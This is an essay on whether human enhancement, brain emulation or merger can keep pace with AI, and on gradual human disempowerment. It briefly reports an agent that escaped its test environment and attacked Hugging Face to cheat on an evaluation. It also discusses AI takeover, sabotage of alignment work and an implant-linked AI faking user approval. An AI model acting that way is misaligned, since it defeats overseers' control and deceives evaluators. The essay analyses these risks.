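Pearce admits that proper trials of such changes in people would take decades, which is a serious problem for his forecast. If each round of improvement makes a brain or a program 10% better, and a round takes ten years for people and a month for software, then after ten years the people are 10% better and the software is more than 90,000 times better. AI could shorten the rounds for people by predicting the effects of a change, but somebody would still have to wait to see what it did to a living brain.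 Pearce expects impatient "biohackers" to skip the trials, which would save time and probably cause some of the personal tragedies he foresees.

Biology is therefore likely to lose a simple race. Pearce's answer is that digital computers lack something that they would need to win it.

### The argument from the unity of consciousness

The argument has several steps:

1. A full superintelligence must understand experiences, such as agony or the sight of red, as well as mathematics and physics.
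2. Nothing can understand experience unless it has experiences.
3. The experience of a conscious mind is unified. Someone watching a red ball bounce sees one ball, although different groups of brain cells handle its colour, shape and movement.
4. Separate cells that merely exchange signals can't produce this unity, just as the people of China couldn't become a single mind by holding hands.
5. The brain produces it through quantum coherence, a condition in which many particles behave as one physical whole.
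6. Digital computers treat quantum effects as noise and correct for them, so no program on such a computer can have a unified mind.
7. Digital computers will therefore never be full superintelligences, and they will augment biological minds without supplanting them.

Pearce also assumes that experience is the inner nature of everything physical, a view he takes from the philosopher Galen Strawson. He doesn't think this would make a computer conscious, because it would contain at most countless specks of experience that never join into a mind.

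The step about quantum coherence is speculation, and Pearce himself calls his proposal "little more than philosophical hand-waving" until someone can test it. The physicist Max Tegmark has argued that the brain is too warm and wet to sustain coherence, because its surroundings destroy it almost at once. Pearce accepts, for the sake of argument, that coherence lasts about a millionth of a billionth of a second. He suggests that a mind is a rapid succession of these brief states, like the frames of a film. A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, a trillion times longer, so it is hard to see how such states could do anything useful for the brain. Pearce predicts that future instruments will find patterns in these states that match what the person is experiencing. He acknowledges that most AI theorists would expect only noise.

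Even if the instruments found coherence, it might not explain unity. Superfluid helium, which Pearce cites as a well-known case of large-scale coherence, behaves as one physical whole, but hardly anyone thinks it has a mind. The claim that exchanging signals can't unify a mind is also uncertain. Nobody can yet explain how it could, but this may be a gap in our knowledge rather than a fact about brains. Pearce himself allows that non-biological quantum computers may eventually have minds, perhaps in centuries or millennia.

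If Pearce is right, Kurzweil's merger would be a disaster. Pearce compares an uploaded mind to the written record of a Garry Kasparov chess game. Anyone can replay every move from the record, but it doesn't capture how the pieces felt to touch. An upload might likewise do everything the person did and feel nothing. As the machine part of a merged mind took over, experience would presumably fade, possibly without anyone else noticing.

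### Whether unconscious machines could displace people

Harari also separated intelligence from consciousness, but concluded that machines could take over most people's work. An employer who wants accounts or software doesn't usually need the worker to be conscious. A machine that can't understand agony could still run a factory or an army, so it could displace people without being a full superintelligence in Pearce's sense.

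Pearce gives a practical reason why machines might need unified minds. To act in a messy, fast-changing world, an agent must combine what it perceives into one picture, and he thinks animals do this through consciousness. He notes that a bumblebee could outclass the robots of the time in open surroundings. But driverless taxis now carry tens of thousands of passengers a day through Californian traffic. Either the cars are conscious, in which case Pearce is wrong that digital computers can't be, or a machine can manage busy streets without consciousness. Taxi firms can use such cars even if a bumblebee is still more versatile.

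Pearce also argues that an AI without a mind of its own would pose little threat, because somebody could turn it off. To prevent this, it would have to watch people everywhere and anticipate what they did, which he considers computationally intractable. A recent incident gives both sides some support. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes an agent running on two OpenAI models that broke out of its test environment in July 2026, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Nobody had to settle whether the agent was conscious for this to happen, but OpenAI was able to shut it down, as Pearce would expect.

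But being able to turn off one agent does little to prevent gradual displacement. People rarely turn off machines they find useful, and Kaczynski worried that people would come to depend on machines too heavily to turn them off. Pearce also thinks the greatest threat to civilisation is people fighting wars with whatever tools they have, including AI. A small group with obedient, unconscious machines could push everyone else aside, and his argument does not rule this out.

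Pearce's best reply is that consciousness must affect the brain, because otherwise it couldn't cause people to talk or write about it. Machines without consciousness may therefore reach a limit somewhere. That is a reasonable point, but a machine may be able to achieve the same results in another way, as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Any tasks that only conscious beings can do might also be too specialised to give most people a living. One possible example is exploring new states of consciousness, which Pearce values highly.

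The argument is much more damaging to successionists. Faggella and Alexander both want any successor to be conscious. If Pearce is right, no digital machine could be conscious, which would make replacement far worse but no less likely.

Co-evolution also leads to a kind of replacement, since Pearce expects posthumans to take the place of *Homo sapiens*. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, he compares this to growing up, saying "archaic humans" might become extinct in the way that small children do when they turn into adults. The comparison fits people who edit themselves and live to enjoy the result, but it doesn't account for those who decline and so would never become posthuman.

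## The AI-safety reply that machines will overtake people before enhancement arrives

Kurzweil's merger and Pearce's co-evolution both require people to develop, test and widely adopt implants or gene edits before machines overtake everyone. Many writers on AI safety expect superintelligence to come first.

This objection to the order of the stages applies only to brain enhancement, because external tools such as calculators and chatbots have come before superintelligence. A two-stage account can therefore still hold if its first stage consists of tools, but not if that stage requires changes to the brain.

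### Vinge's two roads

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. This intelligence could come from AI or from what he called intelligence amplification, which meant improving people, mostly by connecting them better to computers and to each other.

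Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. AI researchers would have to work out what a mind was and then make one. He believed someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

He was wrong about what AI would require, since developers built language models without first working out what a mind was. He was more accurate about tools. He wanted teams of people and computers to enter chess tournaments, and he thought people vastly underestimated the internet.

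Vinge expected much slower progress on direct links between brains and computers. A link to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would need to know the visual system's fine wiring and place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. He thought adding a new channel to a fully developed brain would be harder still. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the electrodes.

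Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was also safer, but he couldn't. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one. It might also have no kindness at all, since its makers might not know how to build it in.

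### Why a brain is hard to upgrade

In a chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would come through AI rather than human enhancement. He compared enhancing people to enlarging a bird or fitting it with jet engines, and thought it would prove easier "to build a 747 from scratch".

Yudkowsky gave his reasons more fully in an essay on human enhancement. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the others as they are, so enlarging one may upset the rest. His example is Williams syndrome, which results from a missing piece of chromosome 7. People with it have a smaller cortex at the back of the brain, but their frontal lobes are close to normal. They tend to be very sociable and often speak fluently, but they struggle with shapes and arithmetic. Yudkowsky takes from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon the idea that signals from the frontal lobes dominate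 because the other signals are weaker. If so, a larger frontal cortex might produce similar problems instead of genius.

The danger grows with each change, because each one takes the brain further from the conditions in which it evolved. A fifth change might cause a breakdown even though the first four worked. Some harms might take years to appear. A person's goals could also shift a little with every upgrade without the person noticing.

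Software is much easier to experiment on than people. A developer can copy a program, alter the copy, test it overnight and delete it if it is worse. Yudkowsky also expected AI to be cleanly designed and able to prove each of its upgrades correct. Today's language models are nothing like that, but their developers can try thousands of versions, which no ethics committee would allow with people. His conclusion that AI would advance faster than human enhancement has therefore held up better than his account of how AI would work.

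The argument from fragility has limits. Evolution favoured brains that could run on a scarce diet and fit through the birth canal. Food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean, so some improvements that those constraints once ruled out may now have little downside. Modest embryo selection also avoids most of the problem, because parents choose among children they could have had anyway. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against radical changes, which people would need to keep up with superintelligence.

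Yudkowsky also considered copying a brain into a computer and improving the copy. *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009), a blog's repost of an extract from his chapter, points out that this would take far more computing power than the brain has, because the computer would have to reproduce every accident of biology that affects how the brain processes information. AI developers would probably have enough hardware years before anyone could run an emulation. He wasn't certain of the larger conclusion, however, and said he might switch jobs if somebody found a way to augment people that was easier and safer than AI, and powerful enough to matter.

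### What an implant would have to do

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom doubted that healthy people would want brain implants any time soon. Surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and electrodes can move out of place. Implants have helped some people with Parkinson's disease to walk again, but one group of patients did worse than others on tests of attention, verbal fluency and verbal memory. Someone who can't walk may well accept that, but a healthy person would want a large benefit in return for the risk.

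Bostrom couldn't see where that benefit would come from. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. Extra data would do little good unless the rest of the brain could process it faster, and a device that improved nearly the whole brain would amount to a human-level AI. Such an AI would work just as well outside the skull, where it would be easier to upgrade. As for sending information out of the brain, an implant that picked up a healthy person's unspoken words would give them little more than a microphone does.

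He was equally doubtful about sending thoughts from one brain to another. Computers can exchange files because they store them in standard formats, but each brain represents ideas in its own way, depending partly on its owner's experiences. An implant would have to translate between the two brains, which people can already do with language.

Shulman (2023) also thinks that the speed of thought limits people more than the speed of communication, which Musk wants to increase. He adds that much of the difference in ability between people arises early in brain development, which leaves little scope for large gains in adults. But he suggests that American and Chinese leaders might use implants to let each other check that they were telling the truth about a treaty on AI. This could make the world safer without making anyone cleverer, though a sincere leader may still lose office to one who breaks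 the treaty.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that enhancement would come too late in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that somebody could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but nobody could have built one by 1908, when the Model T went on sale, even with a twenty-year start. They think brains present the same difficulty. A person with a good implant might control ten computers at once, while an AI could control a million and work ten thousand times faster.

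A better implant also wouldn't make an AI share its user's aims, because an AI gets its aims from its training. Suppose a firm trains an AI to sell as much as possible and then connects it to customers' brains. The AI would learn more exactly what they want and fear, and it would use that knowledge to sell them things. To make the AI serve the customers, the firm would have to train it differently.

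The link might improve the training if the device could only read the brain, because the AI could learn directly from signs of approval there. But if the device can also stimulate the brain, the AI could get the same signal by producing the feeling of approval, without doing anything its user would approve of.

The user would also have trouble supervising the machine. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, assumes that any thinking that makes consent valid must happen in the user's own brain. The brain can exchange information with the machine only as fast as it can process that information, so the user's capacity to consent does not grow with the machine's power. If the machine makes a thousand decisions a second and the user can consider only one of them, the other 999 go ahead without the user's review.

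Kitamura's assumption may be too strict. Patients give valid consent to operations without understanding everything the surgeon knows. But this is because they have good reason to think the surgeon wants them to recover. Alignment would have to give people a similar reason for trusting a machine.

### Emulation and the second transition

Bostrom doubted that whole brain emulation would make people safer overall, though it looks like a way round this problem because an accurate copy of a decent person would presumably have decent aims. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his book, the main difficulty is that if emulations come first, somebody may still build AI afterwards, and humanity would then have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one.

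Developing emulation first can increase the total risk even if each step is safer than going straight to AI. To take invented figures, suppose that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and emulation carries a 10% risk. If emulation goes well, the later move to AI carries only a 15% risk because the emulations help to manage it. The chance of avoiding catastrophe at both steps is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%, so the total risk is 23.5%.

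Fairly small changes to these estimates reverse the result. If emulation still carries a 10% risk, going through it is safer as long as the later risk from AI is below about 11%. If the later risk stays at 15%, the risk from emulation has to be below about 6%. The result also depends on how dangerous AI would be without emulation. With the original risks of 10% and 15%, emulation is the safer route for anyone who puts that danger above 23.5%, and much safer for someone who puts it at 50%. This is why the summary says that emulation looks better to people who are pessimistic about ordinary humans' ability to control AI.

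There are some reasons to expect emulations to greatly reduce the later risk. They would already be numerous and fast, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them than over ordinary people. If they were also cleverer than people, they might be better at making AI safe. The group that developed emulations might also have a long enough lead over its rivals to build AI without rushing.

But the argument needs the emulations to be decent people, and they might not be. A copy could be accurate enough to do profitable work and still lack some of the original's concern for others. Even a perfect copy would have human faults, and nobody knows how it would behave after someone modified it. Vinge's worry about amplified people also applies to emulations.

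The research might also lead to AI first. In the online discussion *We have to upgrade*, Shulman warns that understanding how parts of the brain work could let researchers build a brain-inspired AI before they can copy any particular person. Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar worry about brain implants, because even a partial understanding of how the brain stores thoughts might give AI researchers useful ideas.

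An emulation project might lead to brain-inspired AI instead, which can change the calculation again. Suppose emulations would cut the later risk to 10%, bringing the total to 19% and making emulation slightly safer than going straight to AI. If there is also a one in four chance that the project leads to brain-inspired AI instead, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, the total rises to nearly 22% and emulation becomes the more dangerous choice.

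Nobody knows the real figures, so these calculations can't tell us which route is safer. They do show that even if emulation is a safer first step, its supporters also need to explain why it would make the later step to AI much safer, or why nobody would take that later step.

### Halting AI and enhancing people first

Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced people would lose a race against AI, but they still want humanity to enhance people. They propose that governments halt AI research, after which cleverer people might find a way out of the danger. Yudkowsky discussed the idea with Faggella in *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. The proposal doesn't contradict his 2008 forecast that AI would come first, because someone can expect that outcome and still want governments to prevent it.

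*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) adds that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would weaken the case for building AI. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, companies could no longer say that the world needed AI to do it. The essay also suggests that a richer society would be healthier in general, and that fewer people in it would want to build dangerous machines.

Cures are only one motive for building AI, though. Armies would still want better weapons, and firms workers that cost almost nothing. Enhanced people could also build AI sooner, since Bostrom expected cognitive enhancement to speed up science and technology, including AI. So enhancement helps most if the halt on AI development holds, and could make things worse if it doesn't.

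The halt would have to last more than twenty years, even if the technology is ready, because the children would need to be born, grow up and learn the field. Yudkowsky himself once wrote that raising a hundred million dollars was vastly easier than bringing about a global political change. During the delay, some people alive today would die of diseases that AI might have cured. Bostrom recognised that anyone who counts only the interests of existing people has a reason to want faster progress.

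Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* objects to where the plan leads. It points out that Yudkowsky and Soares want to postpone superintelligence rather than abandon it. A 2024 report from their research institute said that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". Yudkowsky has also said that he isn't concerned about being replaced by "a better organism", but worries that the replacement won't be better. He would let existing people refuse brain upgrades, but he has questioned whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children once enhanced ones were possible. The article calls for a permanent ban and argues that our species dies out whether or not superintelligence can be controlled.

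Truthdig is right that this is a two-stage account, with a longer first stage and a second stage that people choose. But it matters a great deal to people alive now whether a machine kills them or they live out their lives among enhanced children. Someone can also support the halt and the enhancement without wanting anyone to build superintelligence later.

### How fast each side is moving

Brain implants have improved quickly for patients. Bostrom described people who spelled out a few words a minute. In 2023, teams at Stanford University and the University of California, San Francisco reported that two women who could no longer speak clearly had used implants to communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Implants that let paralysed patients move robotic limbs by thought likewise restore an ability that healthy people already have.

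Existing implants usually cover one area of the brain, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Electrodes get clearer signals when they sit deeper, beside the neurons, but they can also damage the tissue, and the scars weaken the signal. Merge Labs, which launched with $252 million, hopes to avoid this damage by using ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain and show details a tenth of a millimetre across. The company would also put proteins into the neurons to make their activity easier to detect.

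Most of this technology doesn't yet exist in a form that a mainstream medical device could use. Merge Labs hasn't explained how the proteins would get into the brain. The most likely way is gene therapy, but no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a large enough dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, one of the founders, expects the work to take many years.

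Another founder, Sumner Norman, says that restoring an ability and adding a new one "live on a continuum". This may be true of the equipment, but adding an ability can still be much harder. Cochlear implants have restored some hearing to deaf people for decades, and nobody with good hearing gets one to hear better.

Genetic selection has a clearer route to people of above-normal ability. *HIA and X-risk part 2* considers reproductive genetics the most feasible method of amplification, and companies already screen embryos for the risk of disease. Bostrom estimated how much parents could gain by choosing the embryo with the best genes for intelligence:

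| Selection | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4 |
| Best of 10 | 12 |
| Best of 100 | 19 |
| Repeated selection over several generations of embryos in the laboratory | More than 100 |

In a single round of embryo selection, each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. If the genetic part of IQ varies among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations, or 12 points, above the mean. The best of a hundred will be only about 2.5 standard deviations, or 19 points, above it. These figures assume that a test can identify the best embryo. The gain is proportional to the square root of the share of the variation that the test captures, so a test that captured a twentieth of it would reduce the 12-point gain to less than three points.

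Repeated selection looks far more powerful. Scientists would make eggs and sperm from the chosen embryos, combine them and select again, without waiting for the embryos to grow into adults. Nobody has done this with humans. A gain of 100 points would take people far outside the range in which human brains have ever worked, so Yudkowsky's warning about fragile brains would fully apply.

Any child would still need time to grow up. Bostrom allowed five to ten years to gather the genetic knowledge, ten for the practice to spread, and twenty to twenty-five for the children to start productive work, a total of 35 to 45 years. He therefore expected little effect on society before the middle of the century. Even without the first two delays, a child born from an embryo chosen at the end of 2026 would be about 24 in 2051.

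Developers release new AI models several times a year, so progress in AI doesn't depend on a generation growing up. Kurzweil and Musk both expect AI to match or surpass people by about 2031.

Forecasts like these deserve some suspicion. According to Truthdig, Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come in 2021, and soon changed this to 2025. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that period is nearly over. Hardware forecasts have been more accurate. Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop expected computers to match the brain's power in ten to forty years, and graphics cards reached Moravec's estimate of that power after about twenty-five years.

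I think the AI-safety writers are probably right that superintelligence will come first, mainly because children take so long to grow up. Even if the forecasts are twenty years too early, superintelligence would still arrive before the first selected children were ready to work on it. The order would be in real doubt only if it took until the 2050s or later, or if researchers found a safe way to make adults much cleverer.

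### What a 50% enhancement would buy

Kitamura's model allows a rough calculation of how long an enhancement would keep people ahead. It represents ability as a single number, which is fixed for an ordinary brain and grows exponentially for AI:

A(t) = A(0) × e^(kt)

Here A(0) is the AI's ability at the start, t is time and k is the rate of growth. Kitamura doesn't give a value for k. If the AI's ability doubles every year, k is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

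Suppose AI doubles in ability every year and has just caught up with people when an enhancement makes everyone 50% more able. AI would catch up again in ln(1.5) ÷ ln(2) = 0.58 years, or about seven months. If the enhancement made people twice as able, AI would take a year to catch up, and if it made them ten times as able, about three years and four months. To stay level permanently, people would have to double their own ability every year. If AI doubled every six months instead, each of these periods would be half as long.

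Kitamura is more hopeful than this suggests. He expects people to manage without enhancement until AI catches up with them, and then to use brain-computer interfaces until they reach the limit on consent. After that they could add organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Because this tissue would count as part of the brain, it would raise the limit. It might also change who the person is, and more so as it grew, so Kitamura prefers a mixture of organoids and machines.

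He sees no upper limit to what organoids could add, given sufficiently advanced engineering. But people would also have to add them quickly enough, and he leaves whether they could to future research. If AI doubled every year and brain tissue alone had to keep up, after ten years each person would need about a thousand brains' worth, or about 1.4 tonnes at 1.4 kilograms a brain.

The weakest part of the model is its use of a single number for intelligence. IQ can't supply that number, because IQ scores show how people compare with each other, and someone with a score of 150 isn't 50% cleverer than someone with 100. No other test provides a natural unit either, and the model's answer depends on the unit. If a second scale uses the square root of the first, a 50% improvement on the second is a 125% improvement on the first, so people stay ahead of machines for an extra fourteen months instead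 of seven, even though the people and machines are the same.

Machines' abilities also don't all improve together, so there may be no single moment when AI matches people. Calculators beat everyone at arithmetic decades ago and still can't do anything else. For AI safety, the most important ability may be a narrow one, such as noticing the flaw in a plan to control a superintelligence. A small group of enhanced researchers might find a flaw that nobody else would, just as a thousand ordinary chess players can't replace one grandmaster. Finding it could be far more valuable than seven months' delay.

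The calculation also assumes that AI keeps improving. If a halt worked, k would be zero, and people who became 50% more able would stay ahead of AI for as long as the halt lasted.

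## The argument that competition alone would push people aside

AI-safety writers also describe dangers other than superintelligence with the wrong aims. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined a world in which people disappear because they keep losing to more efficient competitors, even though no machine attacks them.

### Bostrom's outsourcers

The people in Bostrom's story are already uploads. An upload can copy itself as soon as it can pay for the hardware, so a population of uploads could evolve far faster than any animal. It can also hire software modules to do parts of its thinking. An upload that rents an arithmetic module no longer needs to be good at arithmetic. It hires another module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually lets a management module study its goals and run its affairs.

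Each of these purchases makes the upload more efficient. Some uploads would rather keep their own abilities, and Bostrom compares them to people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. They cost more to run, so the uploads that outsource gradually outcompete them. The result may be an economy of modules trading with one another, more intricate than anything today, in which nobody is conscious.

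Even a tiny advantage would be enough for the outsourcers to far outnumber the hobbyists. Suppose the two groups start out equal in number and the outsourcers multiply 1% faster in each round of copying. After 100 rounds there are 2.7 outsourcers for every hobbyist, and after 1,000 rounds there are about 21,000. If each round takes a day, 1,000 rounds take less than three years.

Even if outsourcers outnumbered hobbyists 21,000 to one, a hobbyist could live perfectly well if it kept its own energy and hardware. The hobbyists would disappear only if the outsourcers could take those resources, by force or by outbidding them, so the argument depends on property as well as efficiency. It also depends on the modules not being conscious. Bostrom allows that the most efficient arrangement might resemble a whole human mind, but he sees no good reason to count on it.

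In another of Bostrom's scenarios, minds stay conscious but competition removes everything they enjoy, because jokes, music and friendship take time that a rival could spend working. Some biologists think these habits evolved because they show others that a person has a healthy brain, in which case they might survive for that purpose. Bostrom answers that many displays that take a lot of effort are merely wasteful, so competition might preserve displays that nobody values for their own sake.

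Bostrom's remedy is to change what competition rewards. An authority could tax the outsourcers and subsidise minds that live in worthwhile ways, so that having an inner life was no longer a competitive disadvantage. One country couldn't do this alone, because its taxed outsourcers would lose business to untaxed ones elsewhere. He therefore thinks the remedy may require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or even a shared moral code with built-in safeguards against change.

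A singleton would be dangerous too. Countries that compete can copy each other's successes and take in each other's refugees, but a bad singleton would have no rivals to learn from and its victims would have nowhere to go.

### People as they are now

Bostrom's scenario can't begin until someone can upload a mind. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes a similar process that only requires clerks, managers and ministers to find AI useful. Nobody needs to be uploaded or to have an implant or an altered gene, so the objection about the order of the stages doesn't apply.

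*Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds a step between AI as a helpful tool and AI displacing people. Before people compete with AI systems that work alone, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. For example, one of two rival newspapers might let its reporters write with an AI assistant and so publish three times as many stories. If the assistant also nudges them towards certain subjects and opinions, the newspaper no longer prints quite what its reporters would have chosen, but it may still take its rival's readers. The values behind the news would then have changed before AI replaced any reporter at the winning newspaper.

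Kulveit and colleagues' claim that institutions serve people only because they need people applies to customers as well as to workers and taxpayers. Firms have to please people who have wages to spend. If AI does the work, firms will increasingly sell to whoever still has money, including other firms. People might still earn wages, but the argument requires only that their share of income becomes small.

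Government officials can delay carrying out a bad order, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that automated its offices and army would lose these checks even if its constitution stayed the same.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Until now, ideas could spread only through people, so beliefs that stopped their followers from living and having children tended to fade. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today. An AI system that promoted celibacy could go on promoting it after the last follower had died. Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to drift away from what is good for people once machines make most of it and pass it on, though they don't predict that machines will promote celibacy in particular.

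Each loss makes the others worse, because people usually respond to one loss by using the influence they still have elsewhere. When workers lose their wages, voters ask the state for help; when the state ignores them, they turn to protest and the press; and when the press misleads them, they stop paying for it. These remedies work poorly if people are losing their money and their influence over the state and the media at the same time.

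The claim that institutions serve people only because institutions need them is probably too strong. Many countries have banned bear-baiting, although bears can't vote or go on strike. But the same countries have kept enormous numbers of chickens in cages, so kindness towards those without power exists but is unreliable.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the starting point on different grounds, arguing that the whole framework assumes institutions already serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If they don't, some people have less influence to lose than the argument assumes, but remedies that rely on those institutions are also less likely to work.

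### What oil states suggest

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test of the argument about the state. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax AI by the amount of text it processes, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil rather than from their citizens' labour. The paper predicts that governments that depend on AI taxes will lose interest in their citizens in the same way. It argues that the tax should become law before that happens.

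The paper also claims that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Most Saudi citizens are comfortable by world standards but have little say in how the country is run. Their situation supports the argument about marginalisation better than poverty would, because it shows that a government can look after people without answering to them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, which is some evidence for passing laws early, though Norway still needs its people to work and an economy run by AI might not.

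According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear most requires that people have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic way to get it back. Dependence on machines doesn't establish either condition. But a parliament could permanently lose its influence while keeping all its formal powers, if its members could no longer understand the bills or find anyone to carry out a different policy.

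### Whether everyone would lose power

Some AI-safety writers accept that most people could lose influence this way but doubt that everyone would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that people would still own the firms and data centres after wages disappeared. All income would go to human owners if AI systems owned nothing, and if AI systems earned money, governments could tax more than half of it and distribute it. People would also remain the main buyers of films and news, so AI could produce most culture without deciding what sells.

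The author therefore expects power to collect in the hands of a few people. A few dozen individuals lead the main AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If their AI systems are aligned and tell them the truth, they would know well in advance that they were losing control, and a group that small could probably agree to stop it. The author guesses that a world where AI is aligned and all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

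This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose influence, but anyone outside the few dozen who has no shares, no useful work and no political influence is marginalised whether an AI or a billionaire makes the decisions. Owning the old sources of wealth may not protect the owners either. The English aristocracy held much of the land and dominated Parliament when the Industrial Revolution began, yet manufacturers and financiers made many of the new fortunes and gradually took over much of the power. The aristocrats stayed rich for a long time, so their case supports only the milder form of marginalisation.

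The notes also make a case for the other side. Suppose about twenty companies develop leading AI systems, and each system is somewhat misaligned but isn't trying to seize power. A firm that lets its AI spend a tenth of the profits on pointless projects of its own may grow faster than a firm that insists on control. The permissive owner gets richer than the cautious one, while humanity's share of the total shrinks. People then adopt beliefs that make this seem reasonable, for example that AI has a right to its own projects or that the distant future doesn't matter. Cautious people launch fewer AI companies, so they gradually lose influence.

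That story only works if the AI stays somewhat misaligned for years. According to the notes, this is doubtful because millions of fast AI systems could be working on alignment throughout. If they are honest, they should steadily improve alignment, and if they sabotage the work, the danger is an ordinary AI takeover. However, companies might know how to make AI more truthful and still not do it, because customers prefer flattery, a problem that research alone can't fix.

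Bentham's Bulldog thinks that people might do well to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI, and the notes take the same view. That is true of many decisions, just as most people are better off letting a pilot fly the plane. But passengers can choose another airline, and the important question is whether people could take control back from an AI.

### The objection that people would fight back

All of this assumes that people would put up with being pushed aside. Jedlička thinks they probably wouldn't, and cites the Luddites, who attacked textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička admits that the effects of both campaigns were mostly short-lived. But many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters went on strike, partly for rules on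 AI, and won limits on how studios could use it.

People may also act before the technology arrives. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička suggests that a forecast about AI could do the opposite and prevent what it predicts. If enough people expect machines to push them aside, they may force governments to change course while the machines are still fairly weak. Jedlička calls this kind of disruption a "social singularity". *Gradual Disempowerment* could contribute to one, since it was published as a warning.

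Jedlička expects people to react to AI in different ways. Some would defend it because they had become attached to AI companions or depended on AI firms for their jobs. Others would feel that AI was taking away their freedom and would resist it more strongly as it spread. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the European Union, China and the United States, because their laws and institutions are very different.

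Kulveit and colleagues can answer that differences between countries don't stop competition. If AI brings large economic or military advantages, and Europe restrains it while the United States doesn't, Europe will come under pressure to follow the United States or will lose influence. Selection works on such differences, as in Bostrom's scenario, where the hobbyists are outcompeted.

They can also point out that strikes succeed when employers need the strikers. The screenwriters had power because the studios couldn't get good enough scripts without them, and people whom nobody needs would not have that power. Subramanyam Sahoo makes a related argument in a 2026 paper that *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarises, which is that people's inefficiency leads them to delegate to AI, their own abilities then waste away, and resistance becomes harder. Jedlička concedes that events could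 follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt. But a late revolt might face an automated army.

Jedlička is right that the change is unlikely to be smooth. But a society can still reach the same result after riots, strikes and several changes of government, so the objection succeeds only if the resistance is early and strong enough. Jedlička doesn't say how to predict its timing or strength. People who want safeguards should therefore try to win them while employers and governments still need their cooperation.

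### Whether anyone could stop it

The company Mechanize, which wants to automate the whole economy, thinks resistance could only delay this. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They consider the choice between building AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them a false one, because replacement will eventually win. A thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there, but a cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room.

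Their evidence is that inventions seem to appear once the conditions for them exist. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. These cases show that an invention seldom depends on one inventor, but they are much weaker evidence about whether governments can stop one, because nobody was trying to stop the aluminium process.

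In *Technocalvinism*, Drago compares this view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before they are born. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, so a society can know about a useful invention without putting it to practical use. But nobody fell behind for lack of carts, because the Aztecs' neighbours had none either. The example shows that restraint is easiest when everyone shares it, which supports the case for agreements more than the case for acting alone.

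Drago also cites solar power and the Moon landings, which governments paid for long before they made commercial sense. These examples are good evidence that people can bring a technology forward, but not that they can do without one, since the world has a great deal of solar power and still burns coal. Drago's plan fits the evidence better because it would speed up AI that helps people rather than ban AI that replaces them. People who fear for their jobs would pay for tools that kept them competitive, and the revenue would fund better tools. Drago thinks this market must grow soon, before its customers lose their incomes. The market would last only as long as a person with a tool could match a machine working alone.

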